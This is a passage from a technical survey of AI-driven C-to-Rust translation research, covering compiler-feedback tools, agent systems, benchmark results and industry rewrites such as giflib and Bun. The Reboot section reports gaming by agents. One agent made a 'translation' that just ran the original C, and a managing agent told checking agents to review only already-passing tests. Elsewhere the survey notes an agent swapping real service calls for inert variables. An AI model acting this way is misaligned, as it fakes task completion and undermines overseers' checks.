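In the usual loop, the model writes a whole file before it receives any compiler messages. If it borrows something wrongly on line 10, it may write another hundred lines that depend on the mistake. The tool from *Generative Compilation* avoids this by running the ordinary Rust compiler while the model is still writing. The compiler accepts only complete programs, so the tool makes a copy of the unfinished code, fills the gaps with placeholders and compiles the copy.

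Here is a simplified version of an example from the paper. The model is writing a function that cuts a short header off a message, and has got this far:

```rust
fn format_message(msg: &mut String) -> String {
    let tag = &msg[..4];
    msg.drain(..4);
    let urgent = tag.
```

The variable `tag` borrows the header, and `drain` then removes the header from the message. The last line uses `tag` again, so the borrow is still active when `drain` changes the text. Whatever the model writes next, this can't compile. The tool turns the code into a complete function:

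```rust
fn format_message(msg: &mut String) -> String {
    let tag = &msg[..4];
    msg.drain(..4);
    &tag;
    hole()
}
```

The tool copies the finished lines unchanged and keeps only the part of the unfinished line that is already certain, a use of `tag`. The placeholder `hole()` stands for the rest of the function and its return value. The compiler reports E0502, the tool matches the message to the lines that the model wrote, and the model starts again with the faulty code and the message in its input. The model's input never includes the placeholders. In the paper's example, the model repairs the function by making `tag` a copy of the header.

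The placeholders must not cause errors of their own. The signature of `hole` gives it whatever return type the surrounding code requires, although its body only panics. This works because the compiler checks calls by signature alone.

Some unfinished code needs a different placeholder. For example, the model may be partway through a loop that moves a value into a function. If the loop ended there, the compiler would report that the second pass uses a value that has already been moved, even though the model's next line might replace that value. The tool therefore ends the unfinished loop with a direct call to `panic!()`. This rules out a second pass, so the compiler doesn't report the error.

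The researchers designed the tool to risk missing an error rather than report one that later code could fix, because a false alarm would make the model abandon good code. A later check or the final compilation can still catch an error the tool misses. For a small formal model of Rust, they proved that the method never rejects a partial program that could still be completed into a valid one, and they checked the proof with the Lean proof assistant. For the full language, they rely on informal arguments.

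Constrained decoding, an older method, also works while the model is writing, by preventing it from choosing any next piece of text that would make the program invalid. In the example, it would forbid the dot after `tag`, but the mistake is two lines higher, and the model can't go back to it. The method would also need its own version of Rust's checks that works on unfinished code, and the researchers knew of none.

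### Results on 20 difficult projects

The researchers split the 20 projects into single files and had seven models translate each file under three conditions. In the first, the models received no feedback. In the second, they received the compiler's messages after finishing the file, for up to 20 rounds. In the third, the tool could interrupt them up to ten times, and any remaining rounds used ordinary feedback. Each cell shows the share of outputs with compile errors, followed by the share that passed their tests:

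| Model | No feedback | Feedback afterwards | Feedback during writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.8% / 32.0% | 7.5% / 61.0% | 2.6% / 62.3% |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 46.1% / 35.5% | 3.9% / 61.0% | 1.8% / 61.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 61.4% / 23.7% | 14.0% / 50.4% | 10.5% / 52.2% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 65.8% / 23.7% | 38.6% / 39.9% | 11.0% / 53.9% |
| GLM 5.2 | 60.5% / 25.4% | 17.1% / 51.3% | 15.4% / 50.4% |
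| Qwen 3.5, 397 billion parameters | 64.5% / 23.2% | 13.2% / 54.8% | 12.7% / 53.1% |
| Qwen 3.5, 9 billion parameters | 85.5% / 8.3% | 36.0% / 30.3% | 35.1% / 33.3% |

Ordinary feedback made by far the largest difference, nearly doubling the share of correct files from Claude Opus 4.8. Feedback during writing removed about two-thirds of the remaining compile errors but raised the share of correct files by only 1.3 percentage points. Only Kimi K2.7 Code produced many more correct files with feedback during writing, and two models did slightly worse.

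For Claude Opus 4.8, about two-thirds of the files that compiled also passed their tests in each of the three conditions. Files that compiled only after repair seem to have been about as reliable as files that compiled immediately, unlike in the older CRUST-Bench results. But more compiler feedback did not reduce the share of compiling files that failed their tests, roughly one-third.

The earlier messages did save time. The tool typically reported an error three lines after the place where the compiler would locate it, while the end of the file was 89 lines away. On average, it could stop the model a third of the way through a faulty file. Across this task and the one with changed software libraries, feedback during writing added 135 seconds to the average run, compared with 233 seconds for ordinary feedback.

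Ordinary feedback was more effective in the first few rounds, because the model received all the errors in a file at once. Feedback during writing was more effective from the fourth round on. Both then levelled off, and raising the limit from 15 to 20 rounds got at most another 2.1% of the outputs to compile. The smallest Qwen model reached the limit of ten interruptions in 40.9% of the tasks, often because it wrote the same faulty code again.

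The experiment provides little evidence about conflicts like the one in avl, because the models could not change any signatures and the researchers tested each translated file inside a finished, correct Rust version of the project. A mistake in one file therefore couldn't spread to the next, and the task never required deciding whether a function or its caller had the wrong type. The experiment also used only projects that two strong models had failed to solve at first, so the rates are worse than they would be for the whole benchmark.

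### A repair that loses an update

In the `format_message` example, copying the header was harmless because the function only reads the copy. The same repair can break a program that writes to the data. Take a small bank with one account that holds 100, and a function that counts visits:

```c
struct account *a = &bank->accounts[0];
count_visit(bank);
a->balance -= 30;
printf("%d\n", a->balance);          /* prints 70 */
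```

After this code, the account in the bank holds 70. A line-by-line translation fails to compile, because `a` borrows from the bank while `count_visit` needs to change it:

```rust
let a = &mut bank.accounts[0];
count_visit(&mut bank);              // error E0499
a.balance -= 30;
println!("{}", a.balance);
```

If the model clones the account, the error goes away:

```rust
let mut a = bank.accounts[0].clone();
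count_visit(&mut bank);
a.balance -= 30;
println!("{}", a.balance);           // prints 70
```

The program compiles and prints the right number, but the balance stored in the bank is still 100. In C, `a` pointed to the bank's account, but in the Rust translation it is a separate account that is dropped when the function ends. A test that compares only the printed output would pass.

The right repair is to move one line:

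```rust
count_visit(&mut bank);
let a = &mut bank.accounts[0];
a.balance -= 30;
println!("{}", a.balance);
```

The borrow now starts after `count_visit` has finished. This is safe only if `count_visit` doesn't replace or remove the account. The model can check that in the function's C code, but not from its signature or from the error message, which is the same in either case.

Cloning is an easy fix for a model because it needs no such check and nearly always satisfies the borrow checker. When code uses a moved value (E0382), the compiler itself often suggests cloning. If the type can't yet be cloned, adding `#[derive(Clone)]` above its definition is usually enough. The instructions in the Generative Compilation experiment mention that the model may do this. None of the studies counts how often a clone changed a program's behaviour.

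### Stubs and unsafe code

A model or tool can also get a project to compile by leaving out the difficult code. PtrTrans does this with its stubs, such as the one for `json_parse_value`, a function in the library for reading JSON files. Like the placeholders in Generative Compilation, the stub compiles because Rust accepts a panic wherever it expects a value. But the stub stays in the translated project, whereas the placeholders exist only in a temporary copy. Stubs let the tool continue with the remaining functions. Yuan and colleagues count them as failures, but they would look like successes in a study that reports only whether a project compiles.

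Unsafe code is harder to notice because it can work correctly. If the model turns a reference back into a raw pointer, the compiler stops checking that borrow and no longer reports a conflict. The repair loop in the His2Trans experiment raised the share of unsafe code in this way. Clear instructions can prevent much of this. Khatry and colleagues told their models not to use unsafe code, and for each of the models in the table above, at most one project in 100 contained unsafe or unstable features. A model that avoids unsafe code can still resolve borrow checker errors by cloning data or using `Rc<RefCell<T>>`.

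### Which errors feedback removes and which it hides

Khatry and colleagues also sorted the compile errors that remained after repair. The figures are percentages of projects, before and after:

| Model | Borrowing | Type mismatch | Missing name | Unfinished code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 42 → 9 | 30 → 8 | 13 → 2 | 14 → 11 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18 → 4 | 15 → 4 | 4 → 4 | 44 → 46 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 27 → 6 | 24 → 22 | 23 → 16 | 37 → 55 |
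| GPT-4o | 35 → 20 | 48 → 12 | 25 → 10 | 20 → 26 |
| o1-mini | 34 → 13 | 46 → 21 | 40 → 10 | 28 → 29 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 24 → 13 | 40 → 18 | 23 → 7 | 33 → 35 |

Borrow errors fell sharply for every model, even though correcting names and types lets the borrow checker examine more code and could have exposed new conflicts. So a model can often remove a conflict once the compiler reports it. The fixed signatures probably helped, because the model only had to rearrange the function's body. In unit-by-unit translation, however, the conflict may come from a signature that other functions already use, as in avl.

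Unfinished code became more common for every model except o1. An error message doesn't raise the output limit for a model that has reached it.

Compiler feedback stops as soon as the code compiles, so it can't correct a wrong pointer type that the compiler accepts. No number of rounds would fix the `Box<u8>` with room for one byte or the null pointers in bzip2, both described in the previous section. A repair can also replace an error that the compiler reports with one that it doesn't. In the bank code, cloning the account removed the reported borrow conflict but introduced a lost update that the compiler doesn't detect.

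Test feedback can catch some of these mistakes, which helps explain why it produced more correct projects than compiler feedback alone. But it can only catch mistakes in code that the tests run. In the 25 CRUST-Bench projects for which Khatry and colleagues measured coverage, the C tests ran an average of 67% of the code. A lost update in the rest would cause neither a compile error nor a failed test.

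## Agents that work on the whole project

In the repair loops described so far, a fixed program selects what the model receives, so the model can't open another file to find out which function frees a pointer. An agent can do this, write its own tests, and go back to change a signature it chose earlier. In several studies from 2026, agents got every project to compile, including some with tens of thousands of lines of C whose translations contained very little unsafe code. The translations varied much more in how well they preserved the original program. It is hard to tell how much having the whole source helps, because agents differ from older tools in several ways at once.

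### The TRACTOR programme

DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, funds several teams building translators under a programme called TRACTOR ("Translating All C to Rust"). The goal is Rust of the quality and style that a skilled developer would produce, according to DARPA's *Translating All C to Rust*. Wallach (2026), the programme's manager, cites an industry estimate in *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all* that rewriting a billion lines of code would cost $1 trillion.

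Six teams started in June 2025, and a group at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tests their tools. Barrett-Wilt (2025) reports in *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* that one team, from four universities, received $5 million. The teams disagree about how much to trust language models. Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR*, which presents one team's tools, warns that relying purely on AI leads to compiler errors and hallucinations. ACTOR, which DARPA also funds, leaves almost everything to a language model.

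### How ACTOR works

Schesch and Ernst, in *Agentic C to Rust translation*, built ACTOR from an ordinary coding agent and two written prompts. It has no program analysis of its own. The agent gets a folder with all the C source files and works in two steps:

1. In the translation step, a prompt of 116 to 536 words asks for Rust that produces exactly the same output as the C. The agent plans the work, writes the code, compiles it and fixes errors until the project builds. It can hand parts of a large project to subagents, which start with an empty context and a narrower task.
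2. In the validation step, a second prompt asks the agent to test the Rust against the C. For a library, the agent writes tests that load both versions, call the same functions with the same inputs and compare the results. It starts with the lowest-level functions and works upward. If the two versions differ, the agent must change the Rust, even where the C has a bug.

The agent has no access to the tests that Schesch and Ernst use for scoring.

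ACTOR was evaluated on the TRACTOR benchmark, which has 338 cases. Of these, 210 are separate programs and libraries, most of them under a thousand lines. The other 128 are versions of SPHINCS+, the digital signature scheme that C2Rust mistranslated. They are all built from the same 6,611-line source, with different settings such as the choice of hash function. A single mistake in the shared code can therefore lose more than a third of the total score.

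Three agent products, Codex, Kiro and Claude Code, ran ACTOR's prompts. Codex used GPT-5.4, and Schesch and Ernst do not name the models the other two used. For comparison, three models received each complete project in a single request with similar instructions, but could not compile or revise anything.

| System | Compiled, of 338 | Passed, of 338 | Compiled, of 210 without SPHINCS+ | Passed, of 210 |
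|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACTOR, Kiro | 338 | 325 | 210 | 197 |
| ACTOR, Claude Code | 338 | 319 | 210 | 203 |
| ACTOR, Codex with GPT-5.4 | 337 | 244 | 209 | 200 |
| GPT-5.4, single request | 189 | 154 | 189 | 154 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, single request | 186 | 156 | 186 | 156 |
| Kimi K2.5, single request | 157 | 118 | 157 | 118 |

The 128 versions of SPHINCS+ exaggerate the differences in scores. All three single requests failed on every version, and GPT-5.4 in Codex passed only 44 because it reproduced just one of the hash functions correctly. In what appears to be an earlier version of the paper, Schesch and Ernst report 80 passes for Kiro instead of 128, but all other scores are the same. On the other 210 cases, the three agents are within six passes of each other. C2Rust passed 204 of them, slightly more than any of the agents, but about 70% of its code was unsafe.

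GPT-5.4 is the most informative comparison because it appears in both halves of the table. Working as an agent raised its compile rate on the 210 cases from 90% to nearly 100% and its pass rate from 73% to 95%.

### Which instructions mattered

Schesch and Ernst also removed parts of the translation prompt, one at a time, and ran ACTOR again with Claude Code. They did this on TRACTOR and on 87 of the 100 CRUST-Bench projects, leaving out 13 with tests that no translation could pass. The figures are the numbers of cases that passed:

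| Removed from the prompt | TRACTOR, of 338 | CRUST-Bench, of 87 | CRUST-Bench with its tests supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 319 | 56 | 75 |
| Dividing the work into subtasks | 313 | 56 | 79 |
| Compiling, fixing errors and repeating | 249 | 31 | 73 |
| Handling several build configurations | 204 | 55 | 76 |
| All of this guidance | 171 | 41 | 75 |

Telling the agent to compile and repeat made a large difference, even though it could run the compiler either way. Without the instruction, it stopped too early on the harder cases. SPHINCS+ could account for most of the drop of 70 on TRACTOR, but the CRUST-Bench score also fell by almost half, and that benchmark has no such program. When the agent had the benchmark's tests, the instruction hardly mattered, probably because a failing test clearly shows that the work isn't finished.

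The agent translated more CRUST-Bench projects correctly with all the guidance removed than with only this instruction removed, which makes little sense unless results vary a lot between runs. Schesch and Ernst attribute the small changes from removing subtasks to this variation, and add that the agent divides up the work anyway.

The drop to 204 came entirely from SPHINCS+. Without advice on configurations, the agent hard-coded a single hash function, and 127 of the 128 SPHINCS+ versions failed. The agent passed 203 of the other 210 cases, the same number as before.

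Validation helped mainly with SPHINCS+. When Schesch and Ernst left out validation with Kiro, the score fell from 325 to 230, and 92 of the 95 lost cases were versions of SPHINCS+. On the small programs, a second round of testing found little that compiling and fixing had missed. Validation accounted for about 58% of the cost, but the cost was low, with SPHINCS+ taking 76 minutes and $3.61 in total.

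### Whether the whole source made the difference

If Yuan and colleagues are right, a model that has the whole program should choose better pointer types. ACTOR's results are consistent with that, but GPT-5.4 also had the whole program in its single request and still failed 56 of the 210 cases. Having more source code therefore doesn't explain the agent's 46 additional passes. The agent could also run the compiler, test its work, revise earlier choices and use far more computation on each project.

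Context may still have helped, because an agent can reopen the file with a function's callers while translating that function, whereas in a single request the same lines are somewhere in a long input. An experiment to isolate the effect of context would have to hide the callers and keep the model, tools and feedback the same. None of ACTOR's ablations restricts what the agent can read.

Access to the source was not enough to get every pointer right. Schesch and Ernst list 30 causes for ACTOR's failed cases, and 12 of them are the same mistake in Claude Code's translation of SPHINCS+. The Rust copied only part of some data, for example 16 of 32 bytes. Unlike a C pointer, a safe Rust type needs a definite length, and the agent chose one that was too short. Kiro's translation passed a raw pointer instead and gave the right output. Claude Code's mistake caused no compiler error, and neither did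 the `Box<u8>` in the buffer library.

Nine other causes involve unusual input. The C programs stopped at the first zero byte, cut off long lines or accepted a number followed by nonsense, and the Rust versions did not. Schesch and Ernst consider the Rust behaviour arguably better in all nine, but the tests required identical output. Three more failures came from undefined behaviour in the C code, such as writing past the end of an array, which no Rust program can reliably reproduce. Only one cause on the list, an illegal hyphen in a project file, stopped a translation from compiling.

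### When the callers are still in C

About half of the code in ACTOR's TRACTOR translations is unsafe, 50% with Kiro and 53% with Claude Code. Schesch and Ernst attribute most of this to the benchmark's tests, which are in C and call the translated libraries directly. C code can pass a raw pointer but not a Rust slice or `Box`, so every function that the tests call needs a C-compatible signature:

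```rust
// C code can call this
pub unsafe extern "C" fn count_words(text: *const c_char) -> c_int

// Only Rust code can call this
pub fn count_words(text: &[u8]) -> i32
```

For such functions, the agent doesn't have to decide whether a parameter owns or borrows its data, because the C signature is fixed and already correct. TRACTOR therefore leaves out much of what causes trouble in unit-by-unit translation.

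The requirement doesn't explain all the unsafe code. In the group with the smallest programs, where the agent and the single request had the same kind of tests, 30% of GPT-5.4's lines were unsafe when it worked as an agent, compared with 2% in the single request. The agent passed 84 of the 85 cases, and the single request passed 71. Part of the agent's advantage may come from keeping C's pointers where a safe type would have been riskier.

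C2SaferRust made the opposite choice. When the model changes a signature, for instance from a raw pointer to a reference, it also rewrites the affected code in the rest of the program (Nitin, Krishna and colleagues, 2025, *C2SAFERRUST*). This is sensible for a complete program, where all the callers are there to be changed, but some of a library's callers are elsewhere. C2SaferRust gave TRACTOR's libraries safer signatures that the C tests could no longer link to. Only 154 of the 210 cases passed, compared with 204 for the C2Rust code it started from.

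Even the complete source of a library doesn't show how outside code will call it, so ACTOR needs that information in its prompt. When Schesch and Ernst had it translate 149 libraries with the prompt for ordinary programs, only 4 passed. The agent had written natural Rust that compiled but that no C program could call.

### When people have written the Rust interface

On CRUST-Bench, the Rust code doesn't have to link to C, and only about 1% of ACTOR's code is unsafe. But the benchmark supplies the Rust signatures, so the agent again doesn't choose them. With Kiro, ACTOR compiled 82 of the 87 projects and passed the tests for 56. GPT-5.4 also compiled 82 from a single request, and passed the tests for 50. With the signatures already chosen by people, working as an agent brought no visible gain in compilation. ACTOR's remaining failures are partly due to the benchmark, because some of its tests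 check for results that the C code never produces. When ACTOR was given the tests, it passed them for 82 projects.

Another system, described in *Translator vs. Challenger* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), kept the function-by-function method but improved the model's general knowledge. One model turns earlier errors and repairs into written rules. A second model writes small C programs meant to break each rule, and the system revises the rule if they succeed. One rule was originally to preserve a text buffer's length and final zero byte. The programs showed that this wasn't enough, because C often keeps a short text in a longer buffer and fills the rest with zeros. Under the revised rule, the model must stop at the first zero wherever Rust code treats the buffer as text.

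| Model | No rules: compiled / passed | With tested rules: compiled / passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 75 / 56 | 88 / 69 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 70 / 49 | 79 / 67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68 / 45 | 74 / 54 |

These numbers are counts of CRUST-Bench projects, out of 100. The rules describe C pointers in general and contain no facts about the callers of a particular function, yet they helped with both compilation and correctness. So some wrong pointer choices come from gaps in a model's knowledge of C and Rust, which more of the project's source wouldn't fill.

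The scores are hard to compare with ACTOR's. *Translator vs. Challenger* reports that C2Rust translated 98 CRUST-Bench projects correctly, whereas Schesch and Ernst report none. The results probably differ because C2Rust ignores the supplied Rust interface and only one study counted that as a failure.

### Large projects with no interface

A harder test is to have an agent turn a large C project into safe Rust and choose all the signatures itself. DARPA's TRACTOR team ran a similar test of six new translators on libgit2, a C library for the version control system Git. Only ACTOR's result was close to correct, and it also received the best score for natural Rust style, 4.2 out of 5. The test is valuable because DARPA chose the program, whereas Schesch and Ernst had tuned their prompts on the benchmark programs. No compile rate or test results are given for libgit2, so it's unclear how much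 of the translation was still wrong.

*Documentation-Guided Agentic Codebase Migration from C to Rust* (Le-Anh, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes RustPrint, a system that first documents the whole C project, covering its modules, features and data flow. Agents use this documentation to plan the Rust packages and write the code, compiling after each change. RustPrint then documents the Rust version, looks for missing features, and has the agents restore them. Finally, the agents translate the project's tests and fix what fails. The paper reports results for eight C projects of 11,400 to 83,700 lines.

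RustPrint produced Rust that compiled for all eight projects, both with Kimi-K2-Instruct and with GPT-5.4. Self-Repair and EvoC2Rust, two older kinds of tool, did so for none of them with the same models. This is unusually direct evidence that a better model alone isn't enough to make the older methods work on projects of this size. With GPT-5.4, 98.5% of the files RustPrint produced had no unsafe blocks.

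Claude Code, running a model that the paper doesn't name, also got all eight projects to compile without RustPrint's documentation. But a language model that compared the documentation of each translation with that of the C code judged that Claude Code had preserved only about half of the features, while RustPrint with GPT-5.4 had preserved 97.8%. That measure favours RustPrint, because RustPrint makes the same kind of comparison as it translates and keeps the version with the highest score.

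The tests are better evidence. Each system had translated the C project's tests for itself and tended to skip tests of features that its own Rust version lacked. Le-Anh and colleagues therefore adapted each set of tests to the other system's code as well. These are the average pass rates over the eight projects:

| Translation | RustPrint's tests | Claude Code's tests |
|---|---|---|
| RustPrint with GPT-5.4 | 98.0% | 99.4% |
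| RustPrint with Kimi-K2-Instruct | 92.2% | 98.2% |
| Claude Code | 66.2% | 93.5% |

Judged only by its own tests, Claude Code would look almost as good as RustPrint. Its score on the other set of tests is much lower because they include features it left out. An agent that writes both the program and the tests can leave the same feature out of both.

### The same model with and without a written plan

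RustPrint and Claude Code may have used different models, which makes their comparison less certain. *Req2Rust* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test that used DeepSeek-V4-Pro for both sides. The test covered seven general projects and five modules of the operating system OpenHarmony, each with 5,012 to 26,537 lines. All were in C++, an extension of C in which much behaviour is implicit, such as cleanup code that runs when an object goes out of scope.

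Req2Rust has the model write down what the translation must preserve. The model then writes a design that assigns each requirement to a Rust file and function and gives the function signatures, before writing any code. Afterward, agents correct the code using reports on compile errors, differences in behaviour and avoidable unsafe code. The baseline was Claude Code working directly on the source.

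All 12 projects compiled on both sides. On the general projects, Req2Rust passed 91.9% of the tests and Claude Code 69.5%. On OpenHarmony, the rates were 87.9% and 45.4%. Versions of Req2Rust with parts removed show where the general projects' results came from:

| Version | Compiled, of 7 | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| First draft from the written design | 0 | 0% |
| With compiler feedback, but no check of behaviour | 7 | 28.1% |
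| Complete system | 7 | 91.9% |
| Claude Code without the design | 7 | 69.5% |

The model wrote each first draft from a design that covered the whole project and fixed the signatures in advance, but none of the seven drafts compiled. Compiler feedback got all of them to compile, but most of the tests still failed. Even with a plan of the whole program, these projects needed both compiler feedback and a comparison with the source.

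In paho.mqtt.cpp, a messaging library, the version without the behaviour check correctly recorded that a message had been delivered and woke any waiting code. It did not notify the listener or remove the finished message from the client's list, but neither omission breaks a Rust rule.

Req2Rust leads partly because it kept close to the original interface. On paho.mqtt.cpp, Claude Code passed only 3.3% of the tests, mostly because it had changed the constructors and access functions that the tests call. A developer free to change the callers might not mind these changes. On uriparser, a library for parsing web addresses, Claude Code did better than Req2Rust, passing 93.3% of the tests against 83.3%.

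Claude Code's output also contained less unsafe code than Req2Rust's, for a reason similar to the one in C2SaferRust. The OpenHarmony window manager has to call graphics services that are still in C++, which requires unsafe code in Rust. Req2Rust made those calls, while Claude Code mostly replaced them with variables inside the Rust program, which need no unsafe code but have no effect on the actual windows.

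### Six interpreters without unsafe code

*Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (Wang, Paulsen and colleagues, 2026) reports the strictest test of safe Rust. The study covers six interpreters (programs that run code written in another language), which range from 6,332 to 23,271 lines of C. The translation system, Reboot, used Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code. It had no Rust interface to follow and was not allowed to leave any unsafe blocks in the result.

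Reboot's agents first make the C program smaller. They reduced mujs, a JavaScript interpreter, by removing one or a few features at a time, such as regular expressions or exceptions, until it could do little more than print a fixed text. They translated the reduced interpreter into Rust and then restored the features in reverse order. Every step produces a complete program, so the tests can run on it. Other agents check the tests and review the code before the next step.

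Restoring regular expressions in mujs shows the kind of redesign this permits. In C, a central structure holds pointers to the compiled expression and to a block of memory for temporary data, so that the error handler can free both after an error. In the Rust version, a local variable owns the compiled expression, and each temporary item has its own `Box`. Rust frees them automatically, and functions return a `Result`, Rust's type for a value or an error, instead of jumping to the error handler. This redesign affected the signature of every function that used the structure, so a tool that had already finalized those signatures could not have done it.

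All six translations compiled and passed every test that the agents had. The researchers also wrote tests that the agents never had access to, and ran the experiment again without removing features first:

| Interpreter | Lines of C | Unseen tests passed | Same, without removing features |
|---|---|---|---|
| awk | 6,332 | 78.8% | 71.9% |
| gnu-bc | 7,525 | 78.6% | 67.5% |
| wren | 8,325 | 91.8% | 85.6% |
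| picoc | 8,486 | 69.5% | 49.0% |
| mujs | 17,090 | 74.8% | 65.6% |
| pocketpy | 23,271 | 61.6% | 14.8% and 48.8% in two failed attempts |

In both versions, the agents could read the whole C program. Dividing the work into testable steps still raised the pass rate for every interpreter, although the researchers ran most versions only once. ACTOR's instruction to divide the work brought no clear gain, but most of its programs were tiny, and the agent could choose its own subtasks. How the work is divided seems to matter more with larger programs.

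Two attempts to translate pocketpy, an interpreter for a subset of Python, failed. In the first, the translating agent wrote a program that ran the original C version. Another agent caught this, but the managing agent later declared the task too complex and gave up. The researchers then removed its option to give up, and in the second attempt the managing agent told the checking agents to look only at tests that already passed.

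Each successful translation took 28 to 90 hours and cost between $460 and $1,780, and people stepped in 1 to 11 times, usually to clarify the task. The Rust programs took 1.2 to 2.6 times as long as the C programs to run their tests. The Rust version of mujs uses `Rc<RefCell<T>>` in place of the C version's garbage collector, which finds and frees unused data, so objects that refer to each other in a circle are never freed.

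The translation did remove memory errors. The researchers put 20 known vulnerabilities back into the C code of mujs and translated it again. In the Rust version, 14 were gone and 4 led to a crash or another failure instead of corrupting memory. The remaining 2 let an attacker exhaust the program's stack memory with endlessly nested calls, which safe Rust doesn't prevent.

All these studies used models that newer ones have since overtaken, so the test failures probably overstate the difficulty for the best current models.

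### One function at a time, with people handling the rest

An agent may not need to see the whole project at every step if the connections between functions are handled separately. Sartakov (2026), in *From C to Idiomatic Rust*, translated iodine, a network tool with about 12,500 lines of C, almost entirely one function at a time. C2Rust first produced a working but unsafe Rust version. An agent then rewrote each of 168 functions, beginning with those that call no others and starting with an empty context each time. After every change, the program had to compile and carry real network traffic for at least 30 seconds. Of the models Sartakov tried, Qwen3.6-27B, a small model, needed the fewest attempts.

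The agent did change what pointers meant. One function reads a name from a network packet:

```c
int readname(char *packet, int packetlen, char **src, char *dst, int length)
```

Here `src` leads to another pointer, which marks the current place inside `packet`. In Rust, `packet` and its length became a single slice, and `src` became a position in it:

```rust
fn readname(packet: &[u8], src_pos: &mut usize, dst: &mut [u8], length: usize) -> i32
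```

A number can't conflict with a borrow of the packet, so this avoids the kind of overlap that caused the errors in Quadtree. Sartakov could let the agent change such signatures because the whole program was already in Rust and the compiler would report every caller that no longer matched the new signature.

Other problems needed a person to fix them. C2Rust had translated each C file separately, so a structure that several files used became several incompatible Rust types. The structure `sockaddr_storage`, for example, existed in six versions. Functions that used different versions could not call each other, and the agent could not rewrite them or their callers until Sartakov had merged the types. The agent could not discover this mismatch from a single function.

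Global variables that several functions change caused a different problem. Safe Rust can protect such a variable with a lock, which only one piece of code may hold at a time. Converting three of these variables together produced a program that compiled and set up its network connection but transferred nothing, because code was waiting for locks that were never released. Sartakov then converted them one at a time, testing the program with real traffic after each. The translation took 37 developer hours over four working days, and some unsafe code remained where the program deals directly with the operating system.

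## AI-assisted rewrites of software in use

Sartakov's translation of iodine was one researcher's trial, but during 2026 several companies and open-source projects replaced code that they or their users depend on. Their accounts include details that benchmarks leave out, such as which mistakes surfaced after release, though most were written by people with a reason to want the rewrite to look good.

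### Old and new giflib side by side

Google translated a GIF library of only about 3,000 lines of C into Rust. According to the Taiwanese news report *谷歌Gemini AI助C程式碼移植Rust 意外揪出零日漏洞* (何, 2026), engineers Bastian Kersting and Max Hils had the language model Gemini write the Rust. They kept the C library's original symbol definitions so that existing C code could use the Rust version.

Gemini's first version needed manual corrections. Pointer ownership and lifetimes were the difficult parts, especially where the Rust code exchanges data with C. All of giflib fits in a current model's context window, so splitting the code into pieces was not necessarily the problem. But some of the code that calls giflib was outside the source, as with ACTOR's libraries.

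To check the result, Google used differential fuzzing. Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs, often made by changing real files at random, and watching for crashes. The differential kind runs two programs on every input and compares what they produce. In outline, such a test is very short:

```rust
fuzz_target!(|file: &[u8]| {
    let old = decode_in_c(file);
    let new = decode_in_rust(file);
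    assert_eq!(old, new);
});
```

The fuzzing tool runs this code repeatedly, with a different `file` each time, and saves any file for which the two results differ. Nobody has to work out the expected results in advance, because the old program produces them.

Google compared the two versions on more than 30 million real GIF files to check that ordinary pictures still look the same, and required the decoded images to match bit for bit. Google also ran 200 million rounds of fuzzing over six days. Fuzzing generates mostly broken files, which matters for security because attackers send files that are broken on purpose.

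When the C and Rust programs give different results, either could be wrong. Suppose a corrupt image file is marked as having 100 pixels but contains 150. The C version might write the extra 50 past the end of its memory, while the Rust version stops with an error. The Rust version is correct here, but someone has to recognise that. Google's checks exposed two faults in the original C. One occurred in a rare case in the code that unpacks compressed image data, and the other was a write outside the allocated memory, which an earlier patch had introduced.

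Outside researchers later reported the second fault too. Oracle's *CVE-2026-26740* (2026), a security notice from March, describes a function that overwrites a block of data without checking how much memory the block has. Unlike a Rust slice, a C pointer to the block doesn't carry its length. Google had already switched its own systems to the Rust version, so the flaw did not affect them.

Differential fuzzing can miss errors. If the translation copies a mistake from the C code, both programs give the same wrong answer and the test passes. The fuzzer may never generate a file that reaches some rarely used line, and comparing pictures won't reveal a memory leak. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) reports that the library kept its speed, and concludes that AI translations still need human oversight.

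Google was confident enough to remove the operating system sandboxes that had isolated the image decoder. This shortened the longest delays, but the sandboxes no longer limit the damage from a mistake in any unsafe code at the interface with C.

### Bun's table of lifetimes

Bun, a program for running and building JavaScript applications, is almost 180 times the size of giflib. It was written in Zig, a newer language that, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer. Like a C pointer, a Zig pointer `*T` doesn't specify ownership, and Bun's developers had a long list of crashes and leaks caused by mistakes about ownership.

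The fullest account of the rewrite is *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred, 2026), by Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, who signs it with his first name. Sumner reports that AI agents translated 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days in May 2026. He has an interest in the outcome because he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and the agents ran on a version of Claude Fable 5 that Anthropic had not yet released.

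Before any translation began, he spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's usual Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote the results into a guide. Agents then went through every field of every data structure in the project. They traced how the program used each field and proposed a lifetime where it was hard to express in Rust. Two other agents checked each proposal for mistakes. The results went into a table, `LIFETIMES.tsv`, which all the translating agents had to follow.

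The table served the same purpose as the pointer facts in PtrTrans, but Bun's agents filled it in by reading the code. This is less systematic than program analysis but needs no special software. Jarred did not try the rewrite without the table, so its contribution is unknown.

Jarred tested the procedure on three files before running it on all 1,448. One agent translated a file, two more compared the Rust with the Zig and with both guides, and a fourth applied their corrections. Up to 64 agents worked at once. At first, several used Git commands that disrupted one another's unfinished work, so he had to forbid those commands.

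### Sixteen thousand compiler errors

He also forbade the agents to run the compiler while translating, because compiling was too slow with so many agents sharing a machine. They therefore translated the whole program into Rust before anyone tried to compile it.

The hardest errors concerned the project's layout. Rust code is divided into packages called crates, and two crates can't depend on each other. Zig had compiled Bun as a single unit, so Bun's parts referred to one another freely. Jarred wanted to split the code into about 100 crates to make compiling faster, so agents had to work out where to move the code that created circular dependencies.

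Removing the circular dependencies exposed about 16,000 more errors, or 11 per original file. The total doesn't show how many concerned ownership or borrowing, but it fits the pattern in the RustRepoTrans counts, where names and project structure caused most of the errors.

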